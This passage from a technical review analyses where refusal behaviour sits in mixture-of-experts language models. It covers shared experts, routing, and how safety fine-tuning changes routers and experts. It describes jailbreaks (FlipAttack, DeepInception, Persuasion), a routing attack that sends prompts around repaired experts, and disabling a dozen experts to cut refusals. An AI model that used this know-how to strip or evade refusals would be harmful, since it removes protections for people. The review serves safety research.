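| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | None | Balancing loss on each micro-batch |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 1 | Biases, plus a very weak loss on each sequence |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | None | Balancing loss over the global batch |
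| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 3.1% | None | Balancing loss (reported for gpt-oss-20b) |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also has a shared expert, and it has still more routed experts, which lowers the even share to 2.1%.

Li reports that Qwen3 removed the shared expert and relied on global-batch balancing to let common abilities form among the routed experts. Qwen later brought shared experts back. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) list Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 among the models that have them, along with DeepSeek-V4, Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B and several GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The paper calls shared experts the prevailing choice in the industry.

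Shared experts also vary in size. Meng and colleagues count 5,632 hidden units in Qwen1.5-MoE's shared expert and only 512 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's. The total number of possible expert combinations can overstate how many a router can use. DeepSeek-V3 has about 410 trillion possible sets of 8 experts per layer, but its experts are spread across eight groups of processors, and to limit communication, the router can use at most four of those groups for each token. This rule excludes at least three-quarters of the sets.

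### Two predictions for safety

A shared expert is well suited to behavior that a model needs on any topic. Dangerous requests can concern chemistry, computer security or finance, and the router may send these to different experts. The shared expert processes all of them, so safety examples on every subject train the same weights. Without a shared expert, each routed expert would be trained mainly on safety examples from the subjects it handles, unless the router learned to send dangerous requests to the same experts whatever their subject.

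Meng and colleagues compared the density of neurons they classed as safety-relevant in the shared and routed experts of four models. The density was lower in the shared experts of all four. It was 0.63 times that of the routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, and 0.86 to 0.89 times in DeepSeekMoE 16B, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. This is some evidence that safety training did not put refusal mainly in shared experts, because that should have made the density higher there.

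Shared experts could still matter more than their size suggests, because they run on every token. DeepSeekMoE 16B has 2 shared and 64 routed experts of equal size in each MoE layer. If the density of safety-relevant neurons in shared experts is 0.88 times that in routed experts, the shared experts would hold about 3% of the layer's safety-relevant neurons. But only six routed experts run on a given token, so the shared experts would hold about 23% of the safety-relevant neurons active for that token, assuming the selected routed experts have average density. Meng and colleagues use this in a defense that confines safety training to the shared experts.

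Testing the prediction by disabling a shared expert would be difficult. Doing so in DeepSeekMoE nearly doubled perplexity, and a model that has lost much of its general language ability would also stop refusing coherently. Researchers would need to compare the loss of refusal with the loss of other abilities, or disable only some of the shared expert's neurons.

Shared experts could either increase or reduce the concentration of refusal in a few routed experts. If shared experts take over common knowledge, as Dai and colleagues intended, routed experts can specialize more, and a few of them might become important for refusing particular kinds of request. If shared experts instead dominate the output, as in Li and colleagues' models, the router could send harmful requests to distinctive routed experts that have little effect on refusal. The model would then have routing concentration but little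 causal concentration among its routed experts.

The second prediction is that small experts can confine a narrow behavior to a smaller part of the model. Suppose refusal needs a quarter of the capacity of one large expert. In a layer with 16 large experts, disabling that expert would remove 6.3% of the layer's expert capacity, most of it unrelated to refusal. If the layer instead had 64 experts, each a quarter of the size, refusal could fit into one, and disabling that expert would remove only 1.6%. An attacker could then remove refusal with less damage to the model's other abilities, and a developer would have fewer weights to protect.

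But training could just as well spread refusal over four small experts as put it in one. If each of the four also does other work, disabling them all would remove as much of the layer as disabling the large expert. With billions of combinations available, refusal might also depend more on which experts run together than on any single expert.

Load balancing gives even a small expert so many tokens that most of them must come from text other than harmful requests. Splitting experts and running proportionally more of them doesn't change the share of tokens each expert gets when the load is even. Adding experts without running more of them lowers that share, but it is still about 2% in Kimi K2 and 3% in DeepSeek-V3.

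A small expert might still perform a narrow operation that is useful in many contexts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, such as joining pieces of words in early layers or enforcing formatting rules in late ones. By analogy, an expert that helps begin a refusal could also help begin other apologies or corrections. It would then process enough ordinary text to satisfy the balancing loss while remaining important for safety.

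## Which parts of the model does safety fine-tuning change?

Safety fine-tuning can make a model refuse by changing its experts, its router, or the parts that process every token, such as attention. Which parts change depends on where the router sends the safety examples and which weights the developer makes trainable. In the most direct test so far, a model with every weight trainable learned to resist jailbreaks largely by sending the jailbreak tokens to different experts.

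### Where the gradient goes

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive the gradients that one token produces in one MoE layer. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, meaning the direction in which changing the output would raise the loss fastest. For the weights of expert j, the gradient is

gⱼ Jⱼᵀ δ if the router selected expert j, and 0 if it did not

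where gⱼ is the expert's routing weight and the matrix Jⱼ records how its output responds to each of its weights. An expert with a routing weight of 0.6 therefore gets three times the gradient it would get with a weight of 0.2.

*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* points out that an expert's average gradient over many tokens equals its average gradient over the tokens routed to it, multiplied by the share of tokens routed to it. If a safety dataset has 100,000 tokens, an expert that runs on 2% of them learns from 2,000 tokens, and one that runs on 60% learns from 60,000. Attention and shared experts learn from all 100,000.

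The router learns from comparisons. Let aⱼ be the inner product of δ with expert j's output, which is how much the loss would rise if the layer used slightly more of that output. When the softmax covers only the selected experts, the gradient for expert j's score is

gⱼ (aⱼ − Σ gᵢ aᵢ), summed over the selected experts i

Among the selected experts, training raises the scores of those that reduce the loss more than the weighted average and lowers the scores of the others. If they are all equally unhelpful, training does not correct the router, however bad the answer is.

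In a model like OLMoE, where the softmax covers every expert, training also changes the scores of skipped experts. By the same algebra, the gradient for a skipped expert j is −gⱼ Σ gᵢ aᵢ, which depends on the selected experts' outputs but not on what expert j would have produced. Training can therefore push a token toward a skipped expert without evidence that this expert would do better.

Training on a token changes the router's weights along the direction of that token's hidden state. A correction learned from a harmful request therefore also affects the routing of tokens with similar hidden states, including those in harmless requests.

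### The same refusals in different weights

A hypothetical layer can show how much the changes from safety fine-tuning depend on which parts the developer freezes. Suppose the layer outputs a single number, and higher values make refusal more likely. On harmful requests, the router gives expert 1 a weight of 0.6 and expert 2 a weight of 0.4. Expert 1 outputs 1, expert 2 outputs −1 and a shared expert outputs 0, so the layer outputs 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Safety training has to raise this to 0.8.

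| What can train | Output of experts 1 and 2 | Routing weights | Shared expert's output | Refusal signal | Signal with the original routing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 and −1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Routed experts | 1.69 and −0.54 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Router | 1 and −1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shared expert | 1 and −1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

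When fine-tuning updates only the routed experts, expert 1 changes 1.5 times as much as expert 2 because its routing weight is 1.5 times as large. When fine-tuning updates only the router, neither expert changes. The resulting model refuses just as well as the others until something restores the old routing, which a jailbreak might do by shifting weight back to expert 2.

If the shared expert, the routed experts and the router are all trainable, a small gradient step changes all three. In this example, about half the improvement would come from the shared expert and about a quarter from each of the other two. The proportions in a real model would also depend on how many weights each part has and on the learning rates.

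### Training some parts and freezing others

The oldest evidence comes from Zoph and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same model on SuperGLUE several times, updating a different set of weights each time. Updating everything except the MoE layers worked about as well as updating the whole model. Updating only the MoE layers worked much worse, even though they held about 80% of the weights. Zoph and colleagues suggest this is because only one in four feed-forward layers had experts and each token used at most two experts per layer, so updating those layers changed little of the computation on each token.

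This result shows that a model can learn new tasks without changing its experts. It may not hold for current models, many of which have experts in nearly every layer and use about eight per token. It also doesn't show which parts of the model change when all of them can be trained.

In 2024, DeepSeek's researchers took nearly the opposite approach with expert-specialized fine-tuning. Their method runs a sample of the task's data through the model, finds the routed experts it activates most, and trains only those. The other routed experts, the shared experts, the router and attention stay frozen. They found this could match full fine-tuning on specialized tasks, so a small set of routed experts can hold most of what such a task requires.

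Later comparisons are less favorable. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, the method scored within 0.7 points of ordinary fine-tuning for four models trained on a small set of math problems, and 0.9 to 1.5 points lower for three trained on a larger set. But the paper describes the method as sending gradients only through each token's selected experts, which ordinary top-k training already does, so the comparison may not have used DeepSeek's version.

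These experiments indicate that fine-tuning can succeed in different parts of a model, though none of them used safety data. Similarly, if safety fine-tuning succeeded with only a few experts trainable, it would show that changing those experts is enough to produce the new behavior, but not that training would have changed mainly those experts if the whole model had been trainable.

Freezing the router is also common in practice. The fine-tuning library Unsloth doesn't train it, according to *Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning with that setting can't teach a model to refuse by changing the router's weights, though the model's routing can still change if its hidden states do.

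### When every example in the batch is about safety

If the load-balancing loss stays on during safety fine-tuning, it pushes safety examples away from whichever experts the router prefers for them. Take the earlier example of a layer that sends all harmful requests to the same 8 of its 64 experts and spreads other text evenly. If safety examples make up a share s of the batch, the balancing loss is

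1 + 7s²

This is almost exactly 1 when harmful requests are as rare as in pretraining. It rises to 1.07 when safety examples make up 10% of the batch and to 8 when they make up the whole batch. Even a wide balancing scope offers no protection when every example is a safety example, because the batch has no other text to fill the remaining experts.

The balancing loss would then push the examples across all 64 experts, and each would learn a little about refusing. Balancing biases would have a similar effect, since the busy experts' biases fall after every batch. Mixing safety examples with ordinary conversations would weaken this pressure considerably. These predictions come from the formula, not from measurements on safety data.

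Balancing in pretraining also has a drawback, because it makes even specialized experts process mostly text on other topics. For example, if 8 of 128 experts are active per token, each expert's even share is 6.25% of tokens. A topic that makes up 0.5% of tokens would fill only 8% of that share, even if one expert processed all of it. We can also infer that if safety fine-tuning later teaches that expert to refuse, it changes weights used mostly for other topics.

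The closest measurement uses math data instead of safety data. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model with 64 experts per layer, 8 of them active, on general web text. Training then continued for 10 billion tokens with the balancing loss on, and one run switched abruptly from web text to only math pages. The table gives 64 times the sum of the experts' squared shares of the load. This value is 1 when all experts are used equally and would be 8 if the same 8 experts processed every token.

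| Time of measurement | Imbalance on web text | Imbalance on math pages |
|---|---|---|
| 38 steps before the switch | 1.005 | 1.216 |
| 462 steps after the switch | 1.029 | 1.006 |
| End of training | 1.043 | 1.015 |

Before the switch, the experts' loads on math pages typically differed from an even share by roughly 46%. Within a few hundred steps, the difference had shrunk to about 8%, close to the even use that the calculation predicts for a batch with one subject. Expert use on web text became less even at the same time, because the router no longer had to balance it. The experiment had no run with the balancing loss off, so learning to predict math could account for some of the change.

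The balancing loss also spiked after the switch and took about 80 steps to settle, and bigger jumps in the share of math caused bigger spikes. When the share of math rose gradually, the loss had no comparable spike, even with the same learning rate at every step. Gradual change may also preserve more of the earlier division of tokens among experts. The rank correlation between experts' loads on math before and after the change was 0.74 in a gradual run and 0.30 in an abrupt one, but those two runs also had different learning-rate schedules.

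A developer who switches from general conversations to pure safety data makes the same kind of abrupt change, but it is less clear whether the router has time to adapt. Eighty steps in this experiment covered about 340 million tokens, far more than most safety datasets contain. However, fine-tuning uses smaller batches, so it takes more steps per token.

Lee and colleagues tested whether developers should turn the balancing loss back on after pretraining. They fine-tuned Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 math examples and compared three ways of handling the router.

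| Treatment of the router | Accuracy on math | Accuracy on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No added loss | 29.4% | 15.7% |
| Balancing loss | 31.9% | 15.0% |
| Soft pull toward the original routing | 45.8% | 19.5% |

The soft pull adds a bias to the router's scores in favor of the experts the original model used for that prompt or answer. Three other ways of keeping the router near its starting point worked about as well, including a simple penalty on changes to its weights. Forcing the router to match the original routing exactly worked much worse.

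Lee and colleagues conclude that resuming load balancing after pretraining weakens useful structure the model had learned. But in their table, the balancing loss did slightly better on math than no added loss, which suggests that leaving the router unconstrained hurt this model, with or without balancing. They suggest that anchoring the router may keep the new gradient from reaching experts outside a token's usual group, but they didn't measure this.

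### How reinforcement learning changes the router

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has already written, and the router can pick different experts for an answer during learning than it did during writing. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts used for the same answer changed after each weight update.

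Routers can choose different experts for the same token even when the weights stay the same. Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two round numbers differently. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran the same answers through both programs using Qwen3-30B-A3B. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different set of experts in at least one layer. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats these numerical differences and the use of answers from an earlier version of the model as two separate sources of routing change.

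The two 10% figures measure different things. Ma and colleagues count a decision as different if any of its eight experts changed, while Zheng and colleagues count the individual experts that changed. If a differing decision usually swaps only one expert, rounding changes little more than 1% of the experts. The update to the weights would then cause most of the 10% that Zheng and colleagues found.

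Even if routing changes by 10% per update, some of the original routing can remain after ten updates, because experts near the cut-off can swap in and out repeatedly. *Harnessing Routing Foresight for Micro-step-level MoE load balancing in RL Post-training* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the total load on each expert stayed stable from step to step during reinforcement learning on math and code, though some experts were consistently busier than others. Routes can change while loads stay stable, since two experts can exchange equal numbers of tokens.

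One common remedy is routing replay, which records the experts the model selected earlier and makes it use the same ones during training. In Ma and colleagues' version, the training program reuses the experts chosen during generation but recalculates their routing weights. This reduced the KL divergence between the training and generation programs' predictions from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense model, and prevented training from collapsing.

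Replay determines which experts can learn. Suppose a model wrote an answer with experts 1 and 2, but the current router would choose experts 1 and 3. Replay reuses experts 1 and 2, so expert 2 gets a gradient and expert 3 doesn't. Ma and colleagues consider this an advantage, because experts that had no part in the answer would only add noise. Jin and colleagues call it a bias, since the current model would run expert 3. *PR2* (2026) adds that replay may block gradients to experts that later updates would bring into use.

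Either view implies that two models could learn the same refusals and store them in different experts. In an example from Jin and colleagues, two experts produce identical outputs for a token, so swapping one for the other leaves the model's answer unchanged but changes which expert gets the gradient. A developer therefore can't tell from the answers alone which experts changed.

These experiments mostly used math and code, where a program can check the answers. They measured routing, stability and accuracy, but not how much each expert's weights changed. If reinforcement learning for safety behaves similarly, replay should tie its updates more closely to the experts that were active when the model wrote its answers.

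### Refusing by rerouting

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether safety fine-tuning corrects unsafe experts or routes harmful prompts away from them in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8×7B. They suspected that full-parameter fine-tuning, which lets every weight change, takes an "alignment shortcut" by sending harmful prompts to experts that already behave safely and leaving the others uncorrected.

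They used three kinds of jailbreak. FlipAttack disguises a request by scrambling its characters, DeepInception hides it inside nested stories, and Persuasion rewrites it as a persuasive appeal. They recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while processing each jailbreak prompt, then made the fine-tuned model use those experts for the same prompt. They did not restrict its choice of experts while it generated the answer. The table gives the share of answers that a language model classified as harmless. RASA is their own training method.

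| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, original routing restored | RASA | RASA, original routing restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the routing removed between 51% and 73% of the gains from full fine-tuning. The rest remained, so changes to some weights outside the router must also help the model resist the jailbreaks. Mixtral showed a similar drop of about 40 percentage points.

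Routing statistics support the same conclusion. On jailbreak prompts, full fine-tuning moved OLMoE's routing five to nine times as far from the original as RASA did, measured by KL divergence. After full fine-tuning, the experts that Liang and colleagues had linked to successful jailbreaks ran 15–18% less often, so the model bypassed them only partly.

The restoration test changes the inputs the fine-tuned experts receive as well as the routing. Because the experts had adapted to different inputs, this could weaken refusals even if they had learned to refuse. RASA is also trained to keep its routing stable, so restoring the original routing disturbs it less, which partly explains its small losses.

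The fully fine-tuned models also performed poorly. OLMoE refused 72% to 100% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its accuracy on grade-school math fell from 62% to between 1% and 37%. Gentler fine-tuning that mixed refusals with ordinary helpful answers might rely less on rerouting. The experiment is good evidence that safety fine-tuning can work through the router, but it doesn't show how often ordinary safety training does.

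### Repairing selected experts

RASA first looks for experts that are active when safety fails. It pairs a plain harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that the model answers. Each expert's score is

share of jailbreak inputs that activate it − share of refused inputs that activate it

An expert that runs on 30% of the jailbreak inputs and 10% of the refused ones scores 0.20. Liang and colleagues call the highest-scoring experts "safety-critical". These experts run more often when the model fails to refuse, although the term suggests that they make it refuse. Some may simply process the strange spelling of FlipAttack or the story format of DeepInception.

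Training then alternates between two phases for three rounds. In the expert phase, the router is frozen and only the selected experts are trained to refuse the jailbreaks. In the router phase, the experts are frozen and the router is trained to route jailbreaks like the plain requests, by reducing the KL divergence between their average routing probabilities. Because the router is frozen in the expert phase, training can't lower the refusal loss by changing the router to bypass the selected experts.

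After training on all three jailbreaks, OLMoE gave harmless answers to 98–100% of the test prompts and Qwen3 to 100%. Mixtral reached at least 97%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3, much less than with full fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues also designed an attack that adds text to a prompt to route it around the repaired experts. The attack succeeded on 85% of requests to the original OLMoE, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA.

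Most of the improvement came from RASA's expert phase. Without the router phase, OLMoE still gave harmless answers to 88–100% of prompts using the jailbreak it had trained on. With only the router phase, it gave harmless answers to 18% of FlipAttack prompts and 8% of DeepInception prompts. This is compatible with the finding about rerouting, because the router phase only makes two kinds of prompt use similar experts and doesn't train on refusals.

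### Do the selected experts cause the refusals?

Liang and colleagues ran two causal tests on OLMoE. In the first, they restored the selected experts to their original weights, and the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts reduced it only to 92%. In the second, they copied the repaired experts into the original model, which raised the share from 10% to 74%.

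These tests show that most of the new behavior depends on the repaired experts. But RASA trained only those experts, so undoing their training was bound to remove much of its effect. Most randomly chosen experts had changed little or not at all. The tests therefore don't show that the selected experts caused the original failures, or that other experts couldn't have learned to refuse equally well.

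Another of their experiments suggests that training other experts could also work. When they applied the same procedure to randomly chosen experts, OLMoE became just as resistant to the jailbreak it was trained on, and more resistant to unfamiliar ones. After training on FlipAttack alone, the random-expert version gave harmless answers to 96% of DeepInception prompts, compared with 18% for the selected-expert version. But it also refused 34% of harmless requests, compared with 12%, and this gap was larger with the other two jailbreaks.

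Liang and colleagues interpret this as another case of the shortcut, in which training random experts disturbs the routing. They don't report a restoration test for these models, so a simpler explanation is still possible: many different experts can learn to refuse, and the choice of which ones to train mainly affects the side effects.

The selected experts are also more numerous and more concentrated in early layers than the method's description implies. Liang and colleagues describe choosing 10–15% of the experts in each layer. In OLMoE, however, they selected 234 to 265 of the 1,024 experts across all batches, and 86–96% of these were in the first four layers. Those layers have only 256 experts, so training reached at least three-quarters of them. Early layers route mostly by the words themselves, which is consistent with the idea that the scores may reflect a jailbreak's wording.

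Different jailbreaks selected overlapping sets of experts, with Jaccard similarities of 0.31 to 0.38, compared with about 0.07 for random sets drawn from the whole model. But if each set had 128 experts from the first four layers, choosing at random within those layers would give about 0.33. The overlap might then reflect the layers the jailbreaks have in common more than any particular experts.

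The location of the selected experts also depends on how their scores are combined. When Liang and colleagues averaged the scores over all batches before choosing the top 128 experts, the selected experts were spread almost evenly over the model's 16 layers, with 4 to 12 in each. Scores in the early layers varied more from batch to batch, so those layers produced most of the extreme values in any single batch, but their average scores were no higher than those in other layers.

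## How concentrated is refusal in the experts of released models?

Researchers can also look for refusal in a model without retraining it, by recording which experts run and then altering part of the model's computation to see whether it still refuses. Two such studies reach nearly opposite conclusions. *SAFEx* reports that safety behavior is "highly concentrated", because disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 93.6% to 71.6%. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson conclude that refusal is spread unevenly across the whole model, and that routing counts are a poor guide to where it is. Some of this disagreement disappears once we separate routing concentration from causal concentration.

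### How SAFEx picks its experts

*SAFEx* uses three groups of prompts. The regular group contains plain harmful requests on subjects such as fraud, taken from several safety benchmarks. The jailbreak group contains the same requests rewritten to get around refusal, and the benign group contains harmless prompts. The researchers gave the model each group of prompts and counted how often each expert ran.

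Using stability selection, a method from statistics, they kept only the experts that made the top N in every sample they drew from a group. Comparing the stable experts for two of the groups then gives two kinds of safety expert:

detection experts = stable on regular prompts and stable on jailbreaks

response-control experts = stable on regular prompts but not on jailbreaks

The reasoning is that an expert that runs on harmful requests in either form probably recognizes harm, while one that runs when the model refuses but not when a jailbreak succeeds probably helps produce the refusal.

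For example, suppose the top experts in three samples of regular prompts are {3, 7, 9, 12}, {3, 7, 12, 15} and {3, 7, 8, 12}. Experts 3, 7 and 12 are stable. If the stable experts for jailbreaks are 3 and 20, then 3 is a detection expert, and 7 and 12 are response-control experts.

Neither definition uses the benign group. If expert 7 were also stable on benign prompts, it would still count as a response-control expert, even if it only processed plainly worded questions. This could easily happen, since the researchers found that routing on benign prompts resembled routing on regular ones. The definitions also ignore the size of a difference, so an expert that ranks just inside the top N on regular prompts and just outside it on jailbreaks counts as much as one that stops running on jailbreaks altogether.

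The counts cover the model's answers as well as the prompts, which mixes the causes of refusal with its effects. The model refuses most of the regular prompts, so an expert could rank highly on them because it helps write apologies after other parts of the model have triggered the refusal.

A more basic problem is that the counting formula assumes each token activates one expert per layer, but Qwen3-30B-A3B activates eight. If the researchers' code follows the formula, it counts only one of the eight experts that processed each token in each layer.

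To check the detection experts, the researchers trained linear probes on these experts' outputs to predict whether a prompt is harmful. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of its inputs. Probes on the detection experts were consistently more accurate than probes on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions.

The probes show that these experts' outputs contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse, or that these experts produced it. Attention may already have put the information into the vectors that every expert in the layer receives. The comparison with random experts may also be uneven, because the detection experts were chosen for running often. The probes used each expert's average output over a prompt, and if that average covered only the tokens the expert processed, experts that run more often would have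 less noisy averages.

### What happened when the experts were disabled

The researchers disabled the response-control experts by removing them before the router chose, so other experts ran in their place. This lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate by 22 percentage points. Disabling two to five experts in the three other models they tested lowered refusal rates by about 20 to 22 points.

The 12 experts are 0.2% of all experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they make up a larger share of expert runs because the researchers picked them partly for running often. Each token uses 8 experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 in all, so the 12 would account for 3% of runs if they all ran on every token. That is still a small share for experts that account for nearly a quarter of the model's refusals.

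With 12 experts disabled, the model still refused about three-quarters as many requests as before. Jailbreaks reduced refusals to 45.2% with every expert enabled, so they probably do more than steer tokens away from those 12 experts.

The researchers also disabled 15 frequently used experts chosen without stability selection. Refusals fell by only 7 points, to 86.6%, even though slightly more experts were disabled. This is the study's best evidence that the particular experts matter. But the paper doesn't report how much the two sets overlap, and one alternative set can't show how much the result varies between sets. A stronger control would disable several random sets of experts that run equally often. Liang and colleagues included random experts in their tests of safety fine-tuning, but *SAFEx* has no such comparison for disabling.

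A fall in refusals can also overstate the rise in harmful answers. In one of Marbut, Wheeler and Olson's experiments, an intervention on gpt-oss-20b reduced refusals from nearly all harmful prompts to 3%, but the model gave substantive answers to only 38%. It neither refused nor answered the other 59%, and some of those outputs were incoherent. Disabling experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B might similarly have turned some refusals into useless text.

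### Do harmful requests go to particular experts?

Marbut and colleagues compared routing on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral 8×7B and OLMoE. They looked at the last five tokens of each prompt and recorded which expert the router ranked first in each layer. For every expert, they then calculated

routing difference = share of harmful tokens that rank it first − share of harmless tokens that rank it first

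In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, most experts had differences near zero and a few had large ones, as routing concentration predicts. Mixtral's differences were more spread out.

Marbut and colleagues argue that the apparent safety experts in gpt-oss-20b largely disappear when all the selected experts are counted. The model runs 4 of the 32 experts in each layer. The top four together receive 15% of the routing probability on average, slightly more than the 12.5% they would get if the router weighted all 32 equally. The first choice has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so an expert's rank among the four makes little difference to its weight.

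They also used entropy to measure how widely the routing differences were spread over experts. The table averages their results over three settings: one without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's prompt) and two with different system prompts with instructions to behave safely.

| Model | Experts run per layer | Entropy, first choice only | Entropy, all selected experts |
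|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 1.48 | 2.04 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 2.05 | 2.95 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 2 of 8 | 3.23 | 3.19 |

Including all selected experts raised entropy by 38% in gpt-oss-20b and 44% in OLMoE, but hardly changed it in Mixtral, where it was already high.

These increases are weaker evidence against routing concentration than they seem, because entropy can rise just from counting more of the selected experts. Suppose a layer sends every harmful prompt to experts 1 to 4, always ranking expert 1 first, and every harmless prompt to experts 5 to 8, always ranking expert 5 first. Counting only first choices finds a difference in two experts, while counting every selected expert finds it in eight. The entropy rises by log 4, or 1.39, although routing separates the prompts perfectly under both counts. The increase in gpt-oss-20b was only 0.57. In OLMoE it was 0.90, while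 the same effect with eight selected experts could produce an increase of 2.08.

The argument from routing probabilities has a similar limit. Nearly equal probabilities are a good reason to count all four experts instead of one. But a router could still send harmful requests to the same four experts every time, even if it chose them by very small margins. The figures show only that any pattern in gpt-oss-20b involves more experts than the first choices suggest.

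Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, also found broad routing in Mixtral. Of its 256 experts, 216 had a similar share of the routing on harmful and harmless prompts, 18 were used noticeably more on harmful prompts, and 22 were used noticeably more on harmless ones. With only ten prompts in each group, a few unusual topics could have produced the differences in the other 40 experts.

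Siddiky then disabled five of the experts that were more active on harmless prompts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 out of 100 harmful requests. Disabling a different five, chosen by how strongly the router's weights for them affected the prediction loss, reduced refusals from 34 to 22. But the unmodified model's refusals differed by 10 between the two runs, about as much as the reported effects. The study therefore gives some support to the finding that Mixtral's routing is broad, but little evidence about which experts cause refusals.

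### Topic or harm?

Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in subject as well as in harmfulness, so a difference in routing could reflect either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, found that routing follows the topic of a request more than whether the model refuses it. A second paper from the same group, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, reports figures for this using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence:

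JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where M is the average of the two distributions P and Q. For a router with two experts, the distance between an even split and a 90–10 split is about 0.10.

The group compared coding and translation requests with versions that made the model refuse. Routing differed between the two versions by 0.035 for coding and 0.010 for translation, much less than it differed between coding and translation. In three models, the experts used for a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request were also more similar than those used for refusals of two different requests.

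To separate harm from topic, the group paired harmful requests with harmless ones that had the same topic and a similar structure. The average divergence within these pairs was 0.101, versus 0.236 and 0.228 in two comparisons that paired requests at random.

Topic clearly affects routing more than harm does, but harm may still have some effect. Removing the harmful intent changed the routing by more than 40% of the difference between randomly paired requests. Some of that change must come from the different wording, but it's hard to tell how much without comparing pairs of harmless requests whose wording differs as much.

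A count that compares harmful prompts with unmatched harmless ones may therefore pick out experts for a topic such as chemistry, as in the imaginary model A.

### Do routing counts identify the experts behind refusal?

Marbut and colleagues tested whether experts with large routing differences also carried the refusal signal. For individual experts, they extracted the part of the output that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, suppressed it while the model wrote its answers, and measured how many harmful requests the model answered. They compared experts with large routing differences to randomly chosen experts with smaller differences. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered, averaged over the three system-prompt settings.

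| Model | Experts with large routing differences | Random other experts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24% | 12% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 12% | 19% |
| OLMoE | 34% | 32% |

Routing differences were informative only in gpt-oss-20b, where the advantage over random experts was statistically significant in all three settings. This seems to conflict with the claim that the model's apparent safety experts largely disappear when more than first choices are counted. If those experts were only an artifact of counting first choices, it would be surprising for them to do better than random ones. Marbut and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b without the reasoning it normally writes before answering, so its usual behavior might differ.

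In OLMoE, random experts worked about as well, which suggests that the refusal signal can be read from many experts. This is only indirect evidence against causal concentration, because suppressing a signal in a layer's output is different from disabling an expert, and a signal readable from an expert's output may originate elsewhere.

Some of the refusal signal also seems to bypass the experts. Suppressing it in a whole layer's output, which includes attention and everything passed on from earlier layers, worked best. Suppressing the signal from one expert achieved 78% of that effect on average when the researchers could choose the expert from any layer, and 54% when it had to come from the same layer as in the whole-layer test.

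The experts mattered less when a system prompt asked for safe behavior. At the layer used in the full test, interventions based on expert outputs produced 76% of the full effect without a system prompt and 46% with one. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention carries refusals prompted by instructions, while the experts store refusals learned in training. They didn't test attention separately, and there was little of this pattern in OLMoE.

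Routing statistics also poorly predict how much an expert matters on ordinary text. For each comparison, Engmann and colleagues took 200 positions in Wikipedia text. Of the experts running at each position, they disabled the one that scored highest on a routing or activity statistic, then separately the one that scored lowest. If the statistic reflected importance, disabling the high-scoring expert should have harmed the prediction more. They tested four statistics, including how often an expert runs, at five layers of three models. None of the 60 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and the average difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations.

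One other measure, the routing weight an expert received at the token being tested, did work, but only in the last layer of OLMoE. A population average, such as how often an expert runs on harmful prompts, lacks this information about individual tokens.

Redundancy among experts probably explains most of the null results. In the tested layers among OLMoE's first ten, disabling seven of the eight active experts raised perplexity by less than 9% on average. In the last layer, doing so raised it by 54%.

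Refusal may be less redundant than word prediction, since disabling 12 experts in *SAFEx* had a large effect. *SAFEx* also disabled experts throughout the answer, so many small effects could add up, while Engmann and colleagues disabled an expert at a single token. An expert that runs often has more chances to affect a whole answer than one that rarely runs, so its usage rate can predict the total effect of disabling it even if it does nothing special for refusal.

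### Which results still conflict?

The findings fall under different senses of concentration:

| Sense | Results that suggest concentration | Results that suggest spread |
|---|---|---|
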